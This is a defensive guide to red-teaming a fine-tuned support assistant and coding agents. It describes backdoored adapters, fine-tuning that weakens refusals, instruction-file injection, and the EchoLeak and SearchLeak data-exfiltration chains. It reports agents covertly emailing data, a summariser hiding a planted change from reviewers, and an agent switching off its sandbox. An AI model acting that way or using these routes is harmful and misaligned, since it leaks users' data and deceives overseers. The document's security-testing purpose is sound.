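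The red team can test this route with a harmless backdoor. It would invent a pump model and file tickets about it, with replies that all end in the same meaningless code word. The tickets would go through the company's usual selection and cleaning, and the team would record how many reached the training set. It would then fine-tune a test copy, ask it about the invented pump, and check whether the answers end in the code word. Repeating this with 10, 50 and 200 tickets would show roughly how many an attacker needs, and whether anyone in the company notices them. The team must delete the test copy afterwards.

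### Looking for a trigger nobody has announced

Finding out whether a model already has a backdoor is much harder. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned models, includes four kinds of trigger: single words, longer phrases, a style of writing such as youth slang, and topics. In its test of a topic trigger, the word that sets off the behaviour never appears in the training data, so searching the data for it would find nothing.

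According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an automatic scanner from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The scanner tries to extract poisoned examples from the model, so it relies on the model having memorised some. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

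*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Comparing the model's internal activity with that of a second model made that text stand out clearly. The pump manufacturer can make a simpler comparison because it has the original model and knows which topics its tickets cover. It can send the original and fine-tuned models the same questions about each product and have an engineer read the answers that differ most. This would probably catch bad advice about a common pump, but it could easily miss a trigger that no tester thinks to type.

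### Backdoored adapters

Many companies fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of additional weights that works alongside the original model, instead of changing all of the model's weights. The most common method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. An adapter is a single small file, which makes it easy to share and to replace with a malicious one.

In September 2026 the software company Red Hat reproduced an attack of this kind devised by the security group originsec. The adapter was a 35-megabyte file for an assistant at a fictional drug company. Of its 270 training examples, 130 taught the model to email confidential research data to an outsider before answering the user. The other 140 taught it to behave normally, including sending legitimate emails, so that nobody would notice a change. The subject of confidential drug research triggered the attack, so there was no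 fixed phrase for a scanner to find. Training took about six minutes on one graphics card.

Red Hat reports four test prompts. The model handled the two ordinary requests correctly. On the two that contained confidential data, it called the email tool and then gave the user a normal-looking reply that didn't mention the email. The tool only wrote to a local file, so no data left the computer. The test shows why a red team has to inspect a fine-tuned model's tool calls as well as its replies, but four prompts on a model with half a billion parameters are too little evidence to tell how reliably the attack would work on a larger one.

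An attacker may not need to replace the file. The program that Red Hat used to run the model has a setting that lets anyone who can reach its interface load a new adapter while the program is running. The setting is off by default and meant only for development, but companies sometimes copy development settings into a live system. An attacker could then load a malicious adapter, use it and remove it. Testing the approved adapter would not reveal this problem, because the fault would be in the server's configuration.

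### Harmless training and weaker safeguards

A company can also damage a model's safeguards through its own fine-tuning, without any attacker. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than fine-tuning on harmful data. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama-2 models for ordinary tasks made them substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

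Those models are outdated, but the problem persists in somewhat newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems using LoRA. Both lost a substantial part of their ability to refuse harmful requests, though less than when the training data was harmful. The choice of harmless data can matter a lot. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) selected harmless recordings that the models represent similarly to harmful ones. Training on these raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87%. The trained models could still detect that a request was harmful, but they no longer refused it. This result is close to a worst case, since few companies would pick such data by accident, and it comes from models that process speech rather than text.

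Researchers disagree about the cause. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations, including a small number of unusual training examples and overly aggressive training settings, but argues that fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. The company could find and remove unusual tickets if those cause the damage, or train more gently if the settings do. Until the cause is known, it can try both and measure the result.

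The team sends the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and calculates the attack success rate each time, meaning the share of requests that receive an unsafe answer. If 10 of 1,000 requests succeed before and 60 after, the rate has risen from 1% to 6%. The list should include requests that would be harmful for a pump assistant to answer, such as how to disable a safety switch without the site manager noticing. Support tickets are full of helpful answers about switches and overrides, so training on them may weaken the model's refusals of such requests without changing its score on a general benchmark.

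There is much less evidence about prompt injection, and some of it suggests the opposite. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested models fine-tuned for one narrow task. Injections succeeded 10% to 25% of the time on these models, compared with every time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a general assistant. This may be because a model that has learned to do only one thing is worse at following any other instruction, including an attacker's. But the paper compared different models, so its results do not show what happens to a general assistant when a company fine-tunes it on support tickets. To find out, the pump manufacturer would have to run its collection of injection attacks on its model before and after fine-tuning.

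### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

The pump manufacturer could put information from closed tickets in the document store instead of the model's weights. The table compares the two choices.

| | Retrieval | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read a restricted ticket | Users with permission, if the application checks it | Potentially anyone who can query the model |
| Tracing a bad answer | The application can log the passages it used | The answer does not show which tickets influenced it |
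| Removing a bad ticket | Delete it and its copies, then update the store | Retrain from weights that never included it |
| What to retest afterwards | Questions that used to retrieve the ticket | Memorisation, planted behaviour, refusals, injection and ordinary answers |

Retrieval has the weaknesses described in the previous section, including permission errors, but the company can correct them one document at a time. Fine-tuning is better suited to general habits that the company would be happy to tell any customer, such as checking the inlet strainer first. Service codes, names and unpublished defects belong in the retrieval store. An assistant can use both methods, as the pump manufacturer's does, if somebody decides which tickets to use for fine-tuning and which to put in the store.

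### Repairs

The simplest fix is to fine-tune only on text that every user of the assistant may read, so that nothing the model memorises is secret from them. Most of the pump manufacturer's tickets could not be used in their original form, so staff or a program would first have to remove names, codes and site details. Carlini and colleagues recommend such filtering but warn that it will miss secrets in unexpected formats or with typing errors. They tried to build a filter that recognised secrets automatically, and it missed some. Such a filter also would not catch a false repair step.

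Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can influence the model by capping each example's effect and adding random noise during training. In Carlini and colleagues' small model, it reduced the exposure of a planted number from 31 to about 3 but raised the model's prediction error by about 10%. Training took 10 to 100 times as long. Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced one measure of leaked names by over 60% on the discharge summaries, more than any other method they tried, but training was unstable. Methods applied after fine-tuning, such as training the model to prefer answers with the names masked, gave more consistent results. None of these methods restores the access permissions of individual documents.

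A company that needs restricted text in the weights can train a separate model or adapter for each group of users. The application then chooses the adapter based on who has logged in, so access control no longer depends on the model. *AdapterSwap* (2024) tested this by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On documents from a restricted source, a Mistral model scored 1.9 with the matching adapter and 28.2 without it. Adapters also add few parameters, at most 1.34% for two adapters and the component that controls access to them in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026).

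The separation works only between groups, so anyone with access to the dealers' adapter may be able to extract any dealer's ticket from it. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, an attack by someone with the correct key succeeded 20% of the time against the smallest adapter and 35% against the largest, so a company should not make its adapters bigger than it needs. One adapter for each customer would give better protection, but most customers file too few tickets to train one. The red team can check the separation by planting a code in the dealers' tickets and measuring the code's exposure through an ordinary customer's account, which should be no higher than chance.

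Red Hat advises companies to treat adapters like program code. It recommends keeping approved files in a private store, signing them, recording what data went into them, and having the server check that it loads exactly the approved version. Red Hat sells software that does much of this, but the advice doesn't depend on its products. A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone approved it, so if the poisoned tickets were already in the training data, the company would sign an adapter that contains the backdoor.

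If a company has trained a model on a bad document, further training on clean data may not remove the problem. Souly and colleagues found that this gradually weakened a backdoor, but at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. It is an even worse way to remove secrets. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data made it easier for researchers to extract pieces of newspaper articles that the model had memorised in earlier training.

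Exactly removing a document's influence from the model still requires retraining, so the pump manufacturer should keep the original weights and a dated copy of every training set. If it discovers a poisoned ticket from March, it can retrain without that ticket and others from the same source. Without the dated copies, it might not be able to tell which versions of the assistant were trained on the ticket.

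## Testing an agent that can read and write files

A model that has learned bad advice from a poisoned ticket can only repeat it, unless the application gives the model tools. The pump manufacturer's assistant can open and change files in the case folder, so a hostile instruction could make it expose a customer's log or rewrite the record of a fault.

Most of the evidence on file tools comes from coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and run code on a developer's computer. They can do far more than a support assistant needs to. But a company might build its assistant on the same software as a coding agent, and the assistant would then treat files the same way.

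### Four powers and the harm each adds

An agent that can only read files can still disclose their contents if it has a way to send them out. It may also be able to read files that nobody thought about. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026), a toolkit for authorised security teams, maps the files that Codex, Claude Code and two other coding agents leave behind on a computer. Other programs running under the same user's account can often read these files.

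An agent that can write files can alter or delete them. If the pump manufacturer's assistant overwrote an engineer's note about a blocked strainer, the next engineer might order a new motor. No data would have leaked, and the damage might go unnoticed for months.

Running commands is the broadest power. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a way to limit coding agents, an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, install software or rewrite a project's history. It can also get around limits on the other tools. For example, blocking the file tool from opening another customer's log offers little protection if the agent can run a command that prints it.

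The last power is changing files that will later control the agent's behavior. These include instruction files, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, and settings files that determine which programs the agent starts and which servers it contacts. Changing them is a special case of writing to files, but the effect can continue after the session ends.

The pump manufacturer's assistant can read and write files but has no tool for running commands. It saves notes on each case and reads them when the customer returns. If the system prompt tells it to continue from those notes, a sentence planted in a note may work much like one in an instruction file.

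### Whose permissions the agent uses

A coding agent usually runs under the account of the person who started it. The operating system checks whether that account may open a file, but it cannot detect whether the agent is following the user's instructions or a sentence in a stranger's README. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, a guide for development teams, warns that one successful attack can therefore do as much damage as a break-in to the developer's computer.

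A support assistant normally runs under a service account, which belongs to the application rather than to a person. If the pump manufacturer's service account can open every case, the assistant can too, regardless of which customer is logged in or what the system prompt forbids.

Some coding tools ask users whether they trust a folder before working in it. Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, reported flaws in the browsers built into Anthropic and Microsoft products, and both companies cited this prompt when they declined the reports. Gal Weizman of Forever told Help Net Security (*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, 2026) that everyone accepts the prompt because the tools are unusable otherwise. He has an interest in making that argument, but users probably can't give an informed answer before anyone has read the files.

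### Why one success can last

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes how a coding agent looks for instruction files in the project folder when a session starts and keeps their contents in the model's input throughout the session. By contrast, the README files in ReadSecBench affected an agent only once it opened them.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, examined how project files reach the model. Claude Code puts the contents of CLAUDE.md in a user message, right after the system prompt, with a statement that these instructions override default behaviour. Codex also puts AGENTS.md in a user message, but without that statement. Everything else in the project reaches the model as the output of a file-reading tool, and models learn in training to give tool output lower priority than user messages.

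The researchers built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the existing code disagreed about a convention, such as how to record progress messages. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each project. The new code followed the instruction file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

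No attacker was involved and the conventions were harmless, so 90.1% is not an attack success rate. A model might well refuse an instruction to steal a password. But the result matters for security because models resist prompt injection partly by giving tool output low authority. If an attacker moves a sentence from an ordinary document to an instruction file, the sentence gains the user's authority.

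Getting the agent to make that move itself is difficult. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex, with two models each, in the workspace of an invented software engineer. Outside text rarely led either agent to overwrite its trusted files. But when the researchers planted hostile text in those files directly, it could affect both the current session and later ones. They compare this to a web attack that a site stores and serves to every visitor, rather than one that works only when a victim follows a particular link. Success varied considerably with the model, the attacker's goal and the sequence of sessions.

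The danger therefore depends heavily on who else can write to these files. Gadgil and colleagues note that users often copy instruction files from public collections, and anyone who does this adopts every line. Some agents also have a tool for writing to these files. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of agents' source code, reports that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, can add memories to a file that it loads in later sessions. Other agents in the survey, such as SWE-agent, keep nothing from one task to the next.

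Settings files create the same problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages for agents, warns that a changed setting affects everything the agent does afterwards and usually outlasts the package that changed it. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists an August 2025 case in which prompt injection led GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, to edit a settings file and then run an attacker's code.

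An agent may even act on another program's settings. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in seven coding agents that involve Git, a program that tracks changes to a project. In each, the agent ran a command named in Git's settings, and ran it outside its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Because the command was in Git's settings, a red team that searched only for AGENTS.md would have missed all eight flaws. The project had to arrive with its hidden Git folder intact, for example in a shared archive, so an ordinary download through Git was safe.

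### NVIDIA's Codex case

NVIDIA's red team showed how ordinary software can write the instruction file when the model would not. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (April 2026) describes a small program that printed a greeting. The program used a malicious dependency, a library of outside code that the red team had written. The developer asked Codex to change the greeting, and Codex began the task in an isolated environment with the agent's internet access switched off.

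The build step ran the library's code, which checked for a setting that exists in Codex's environment. If the setting was there, the code wrote an AGENTS.md file into the project. Otherwise it did nothing, so a developer testing the library on an ordinary computer would have seen nothing unusual.

Codex found the file and treated it as guidance from the project's owners. The planted instructions claimed priority over the user's request and required a five-minute delay at the start of the program, which Codex added. It also added a comment asking the model that summarises proposed changes for human reviewers not to mention the delay, and the summary did not mention it. Codex left the old greeting in the program, so it had not done what the developer asked.

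Several components failed one after another. The build environment let a library write to the project's instruction file. Codex then treated the file as authoritative because of its name and location, although no developer had written it. Finally, the summarising model followed a comment in the code it was supposed to describe.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since a malicious dependency can already run code.

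OpenAI's answer is convincing for the program in the test, because the library was part of the finished program and could have caused the delay without an agent. The answer is less convincing for a dependency that runs only while developers build or test their software. That dependency's code never reaches customers, but a change to the program's source does, and the change remains after the company removes the dependency. Such a dependency might be able to edit the source directly, but the agent would still help the attacker by presenting the change as its own work and giving a misleading account of it.

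OpenAI had also asked whether reviewers could see the change. They could if they read the altered lines instead of relying on the summary. The delay would be obvious in a program this short, but a reviewer could overlook a single line among thousands.

OpenAI's argument also assumes that the attacker can already run code, but later research demonstrated attacks that don't require this. In August 2026, researchers from Novee presented attacks on coding agents in the vendors' own GitHub projects. These attacks could begin with a single public issue, a report that outsiders can file. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that a writable AGENTS.md file could carry an attacker's instructions from one stage of OpenAI's automated process to the next. OpenAI separated the stages and documented the file as an untrusted input. A company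 should probably follow that later decision rather than the 2025 reply, especially if outsiders can send text to its agents.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious package from npm's public library of JavaScript code. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the file was disguised as engineering guidelines and that nobody knew how it had got there.

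Depending on the browser and its settings, a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission, which lets it put instructions where an agent looks for them. Operating systems warn users before they open a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

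Forever's researchers, Weizman and Omer Samet, then opened Codex in a folder containing the file and gave it an unrelated task. Codex changed its own settings and installed the package before starting the task. This worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute package that only opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real one once, in an isolated virtual machine.

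The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, in any project. Deleting the file from Downloads would not have reversed the settings change. Codex refused a short request to install the package, so a red team that tried only such a request would have recorded a pass.

The same approach did not work on Claude Code, so the researchers wrote a different attack. Their CLAUDE.md file led the agent to save a setting that sent its requests to a server they controlled instead of Anthropic's. The requests included the user's login token, which let the researchers use the account. Help Net Security reports that Claude Code complied about 50% of the time. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers could also run commands on the computer within the same session.

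The 90% and 50% figures do not show which product is safer, because the attacks differed in method and goal. Press accounts also differ on what the 50% covers. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) reports it as the share of attempts in which Claude Code processed code from the attacker's server, a more serious outcome than saving a setting.

Forever sells software that watches agents, designed these tests itself, and benefits if companies find the results alarming. Help Net Security's account gives the rates but not the number of attempts. If Codex had complied in 19 attempts out of 20, for example, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. One part of the route has some outside support. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Bleeping Computer, a security news site, checked a demonstration in which a web page delivered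 a harmless file of this kind.

Forever also found that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes. Companies that buy agent monitoring may use agents more than others do, so the figure may not apply to other companies. One planted file on one computer proves that somebody has tried the attack, but not that it is common.

Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. That seems too generous to the vendors, who chose the design and could change it. They could make their agents ignore instruction files in Downloads, or stop them from changing settings that apply to the whole computer. Both changes would inconvenience some users.

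### Harmful content that arrives at run time

Checking every file in advance would catch a planted AGENTS.md, but may miss a project that fetches its harmful part later. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, demonstrated such an attack on Claude Code for 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects reports of AI vulnerabilities.

A developer copies a project from GitHub and asks Claude Code to get it running. The agent reads the setup notes, installs the required packages and tries to start the program, which stops with an error message naming an initialisation command. The agent runs that command, as a developer probably would. The command starts a script that looks up an attacker-controlled record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and runs the text it finds there. In the demonstration, the text opened a connection that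 let the attacker type commands on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions.

The harmful command never passed through the model, so a filter on the model's input could not have found it. The attacker could also change the record at any time without touching the project, so a different command could run after a reviewer had approved the project.

The project contained a script that runs text from an outside source. A careful reviewer or a well-designed scanner could object to that without knowing what the text would be, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far in claiming that no scanner would ever catch the problem. Their post describes a single chain of events and gives no success rate, but it does show that an agent can do serious damage by following a reasonable-looking procedure. Automatic approval is not a dependable safeguard, since the AI Now Institute showed that Claude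 Code and Codex can be misled into approving harmful commands as safe.

An attacker can also keep access after the session ends without relying on the model. Hall and Engelbrecht mention adding a login key or a scheduled job before the connection closes. Testers checking for persistence therefore have to examine the whole computer as well as the files the agent reads.

### Testing on a disposable machine

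The pump manufacturer's team should run these tests on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it can restore to a saved state. On this machine, the team can install the test copy it made for the manual, with the live system's file permissions and some fake credentials. A server the team controls replaces the internet and records any attempt to send data out, so the attempt does no harm.

Each independent run should start from the saved state, because a note from one run could change the result of the next. Xu and Wu gave every run a fresh copy of the project, used a separate settings folder and switched off Claude Code's automatic memory.

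Before involving the model, the team should call the file tool directly and try to open another customer's log. If the tool opens it, the permissions are wrong, and the team can report that even if the model later refuses every injected request. If the team tested only through the model, its refusals would hide the fault until somebody found wording that got past them.

The team then puts marker files, each containing a unique random phrase, in the current case, in another customer's case and outside the case folder altogether. It uploads a log containing a harmless instruction and asks an ordinary question about the vibrating pump. The same method works for all four powers, although the assistant should be unable to carry out the third test.

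| Power | Harmless instruction in the uploaded log | Sign that the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Open the marker file in another customer's case | The tool returns the random phrase |
| Writing files | Replace the text of a test note | The note has changed |
| Running commands | Create an empty file by running a command | The file exists |
| Changing files the agent will obey | Add a rule to use a code word in future answers | The code word appears in a later session |

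The team needs a record of every file read, file write and command, whether or not the assistant mentions it. Falco's Prempti, a tool for coding agents, intercepts each tool call before it runs, including these three kinds, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. But in the 0DIN attack, the tool call was a routine initialisation command, and the damage came from a script that the command started. The team therefore also needs the operating system's record of files opened, programs started and network connections made, including DNS lookups.

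The test should compare the machine before and after each run, including hidden files and settings outside the case folder. It should then compare those changes with what the assistant said it did.

Testing whether an attack persists requires at least one more session. Gadgil and colleagues used three sessions. In the first, the user gives the agent a task that could trigger the planted behaviour. In the second, the user gives it an unrelated task, during which the agent may rewrite its memory. The third repeats the test. The researchers kept all the files between sessions and recorded whether the agent performed the attacker's action and whether the planted text was still there at the end.

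The pump manufacturer's team can do the same with the case notes, but it should delete the uploaded log before the last session. Otherwise the assistant might read the log again, and the team would mistake a repeated injection for a persistent one. Suppose the planted rule is still in the notes at the end of 12 out of 20 trials, and the code word appears in the last session of 6 of those. Then the rule persisted in 60% of trials and affected behaviour in 30%. The company could reduce the 60% figure by restricting what the assistant writes, and the 30% figure by changing how the application presents old notes to the model.

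Another session with a different invented customer would show whether the change had spread beyond the case, as the Codex settings spread beyond Downloads. If the assistant never writes the rule, the team should add it to the notes by hand, as it did with the manual page, and repeat the later sessions.

### Repairs for the case folder

The easiest fix is to give the assistant only the permissions it needs. It already has no tool for running commands, and it needs to add notes but not to delete or overwrite them. If the storage system blocks deletion and overwriting, a false note can still mislead an engineer, but the original remains available.

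Next, the company can narrow the folder that the assistant can access. The application should use the customer's login to select the case and give the assistant access only to that case, so that the model can't choose which customer's files to open. The storage system has to enforce this limit for every route to the files. Help Net Security reports that in two of the products Forever tested, a local web page could read only its own project folder, but a background script started by the page could read the entire disk.

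Limiting the assistant to a narrow folder would prevent it from comparing a fault with similar cases from other customers. Support staff could make that comparison with a separate tool, or the company could add anonymised examples to the manual. The limit also would not protect the case itself, because a contractor's log could still lead the assistant to write a false note about the customer who uploaded it.

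Uploads create a more specific danger if the company built its assistant on a coding agent and started it in the case folder. A customer could then upload a file named AGENTS.md, and the agent might load it as guidance. This would be the Downloads attack, except that the file would arrive through the company's upload page instead of the browser. The assistant should load instructions only from a fixed location that customers cannot write to. The company should also keep uploads out of the folder where the agent starts, because an uploaded archive could contain a Git folder with hostile settings.

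Instruction and settings files should be read-only for the assistant. Marking them as read-only may not be enough if the assistant runs under the account that owns them, because that account can usually remove the mark, so a different account should own the files. Protecting an existing file would not have stopped the library in NVIDIA's test from creating a new one, which is another reason to load instructions from a fixed location. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer improve its own guidance, and an employee would have to approve each proposed change.

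The case notes can't be read-only, because the assistant's job includes writing them. The application can give them to the model as a record of earlier events and keep them out of the system prompt. The model may still follow an instruction planted in the notes, so the limits on its tools have to work even when it does.

Isolation means running the agent's work where it cannot reach the rest of the system. For agents that need to run code, Willison describes running the code inside a sandbox and keeping the agent outside, which should keep hostile code away from the agent's settings and credentials. The agent must not be able to switch the sandbox off. In Forever's test of Cursor, another coding tool, the agent switched the sandbox off after it blocked a command, although nothing on the attacker's page had told the agent to do so.

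Network limits have to cover DNS lookups too, because the 0DIN attack used one to fetch its command. An isolated agent can still produce harmful output. NVIDIA's attack took place in an isolated environment, and the harmful change left it as a proposed edit, which was the output the developer expected. For the pump manufacturer, the equivalent is a note that leaves the sandbox and enters the customer's record.

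Separate credentials limit the damage if the other measures fail. The application could issue the assistant a credential that opens one case and expires when the session ends. If the company had 2,000 cases, a thief who stole this credential could open only one of them for a few minutes, whereas the service account's credential would open them all. Temporary credentials take more work to build, and one that expires may interrupt a long conversation. The assistant should also have no access to the credentials that staff use to edit the manual or that developers use to change the application.

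If an attack succeeds on the live system, the company should replace any credentials the assistant could read, restore the assistant's instruction and settings files from a trusted copy, and review the notes it has written since the attack. If the attacker could run commands, the company should also rebuild the machine. These steps are needed even if the company deletes the customer's upload.

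## Tracing how small weaknesses combine into a data leak

A code word in the assistant's reply does no harm by itself. In an account of its own defences, Microsoft (2025) counts an indirect injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as sending out a user's data or taking an action the user did not intend. Showing that injected text influenced the output proves little, because all text in the model's input is there to influence the output.

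A misled reply usually has to pass through several more components before it causes real harm, and any of them might stop the attack. An attack chain is a series of weaknesses, each of which gives the attacker what they need to exploit the next. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant. To succeed, an attacker's email had to reach the model through retrieval, get past the injection defences and make the assistant call a tool correctly. An email that fooled the model but produced a faulty tool call failed.

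To check whether a misled reply could leak data, the pump manufacturer's team can change the planted text in the test copy. Instead of the code word, the text could ask for an image from the team's own server, with an invented customer's serial number in the image's address. If the number appears in the server's log, the whole chain works. If it doesn't, the team finds the component that stopped the attack, manually gives the next component the input it would have received, and tests the rest of the chain. For example, if the model declines to write the address, the team can give the chat page a prepared reply that contains one and see whether the browser loads the image.

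### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found a way for an outsider to steal that data by sending one email. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The details became public on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (INCIBE, 2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, or critical. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that it had affected no customers.

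"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to click on anything in the email or in Copilot's reply, though they still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

The chain started with Copilot's access to email. Copilot searches the user's mailbox along with internal documents to answer questions. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, so outsiders could add text to one of its sources. A short email on one subject would rarely match a question, so the researchers wrote a long one that repeated their instructions under headings on common office topics, such as leave and onboarding. If the search program splits long texts into passages, each passage has its own chance of matching. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

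Microsoft's injection filter was meant to block such an email before it reached the model. The researchers wrote the email as if it were instructing the human recipient, and never mentioned an assistant. Ordinary business email is full of instructions to its reader, so a filter has little basis for flagging one like this. Ravia also blames a shortage of realistic training examples. He considers detection difficult but not impossible, and his company sells a detection product.

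The model then picked out sensitive information from its input and wrote it into a web address in its reply. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", because text from outside the organisation led the model to use internal data. The attack is a clear case of the confusable deputy that David C describes.

Copilot's next defence was to delete links to outside websites from its replies so that users could not click on them. Replies use Markdown, a notation that the chat page turns into headings, links and images. Markdown has more than one way of writing a link, and the filter recognised only the most common. The researchers used another standard form, which the filter left in place. They could now leak data, but only if the user clicked on the link.

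The chat page loaded images automatically as a convenience, so the attack no longer needed the user to click a link. Markdown's image notation has the same alternative form as its link notation, and the filter missed images written that way too. But the page's content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, did not include the researchers' server.

The list did include many Microsoft domains. A content security policy controls which server the browser contacts, but not what that server does next. The researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch any address it received. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Then they found one in Teams, its chat and meeting product, that needed no invitation. The victim's browser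 contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen data.

The email could also tell Copilot not to mention it as a source. This instruction leaked no data, but a user who checked the citations would have found nothing suspicious.

### Which of EchoLeak's weaknesses were specific to Copilot

Much of the chain could occur in other products, since many assistants read email from strangers and all current models separate instructions from data imperfectly. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta. The overlooked link notation and the Teams service were specific to Copilot, because they depended on how Microsoft had written one filter and which domains it had put on one list.

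The weaknesses in the injection filter and the image loading are only partly specific to the product. Filters differ between products, but any filter that looks for text addressed to a machine would probably tend to miss an email that seems to address a person. Every browser loads images, but a product can be built not to display them. Checkmarx, another security company, quotes Google as saying that Gemini does not render images from external addresses, so the zero-click version of EchoLeak would not work there.

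A collection of known attack strings could have tested Copilot's filter and model, but would not have revealed that a Teams service fetched outside addresses. To find that, the researchers had to do what Ravia describes as tedious digging through Microsoft's services. They knew what kind of service to look for because the general method of leaking data through an image was already public.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, compare eight possible defences with the steps of the attack. In their table, a strict policy on where the browser may load content from stops the zero-click leak, but using only internal sources by default does not. Elsewhere, they argue that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This argument is hard to reconcile with the table's entry on internal sources, but it seems more plausible,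 because a model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives. They worked from public information and ran no experiments, so the table is best used as a list of things to test.

### SearchLeak

Part of the chain reappeared a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes three weaknesses in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise that together let an attacker steal data when the victim clicked a link.

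The link led to a genuine Microsoft page. Its address contained a search query, as search page addresses often do, but Copilot treated the query as a prompt and carried out any instructions in it. The attacker's text therefore arrived as the user's own request, and a filter that inspected only incoming emails and documents would not have checked it.

In the demonstration, the instructions told Copilot to find an email and put its title in the address of an image. Microsoft's defence against this turned any active content in a reply into plain text, but only once the reply was complete. The page displayed the reply as the model generated it, so the browser had already requested the image by the time the defence took effect. This is a race condition, a fault whose outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

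The content security policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but the browser could contact Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's search-by-image feature fetches whatever image address it receives, so Bing passed the email's title to the attacker. In the demonstration, the title included a security code of the kind that websites send to confirm a login.

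Varonis explains that the attack needed all three weaknesses. The prompt in the link let the attacker put an image in the reply, the race condition kept the image from becoming harmless text, and Bing kept the browser from blocking the request.

Microsoft's official notice, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), labels the flaw critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10, which is medium on the usual scale. The score takes into account that the victim has to click. The notice records no known attacks and reports that Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw.

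Both attacks used a permitted Microsoft service to pass data to an outside server. The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing's domain. That July, Microsoft wrote that when it receives a report, it looks beyond the specific issue and protects against the general class, including variants. SearchLeak is evidence that Microsoft missed at least one variant. But the company had not simply left the old flaw open, because the two attacks entered by different routes and the image got through for different reasons.

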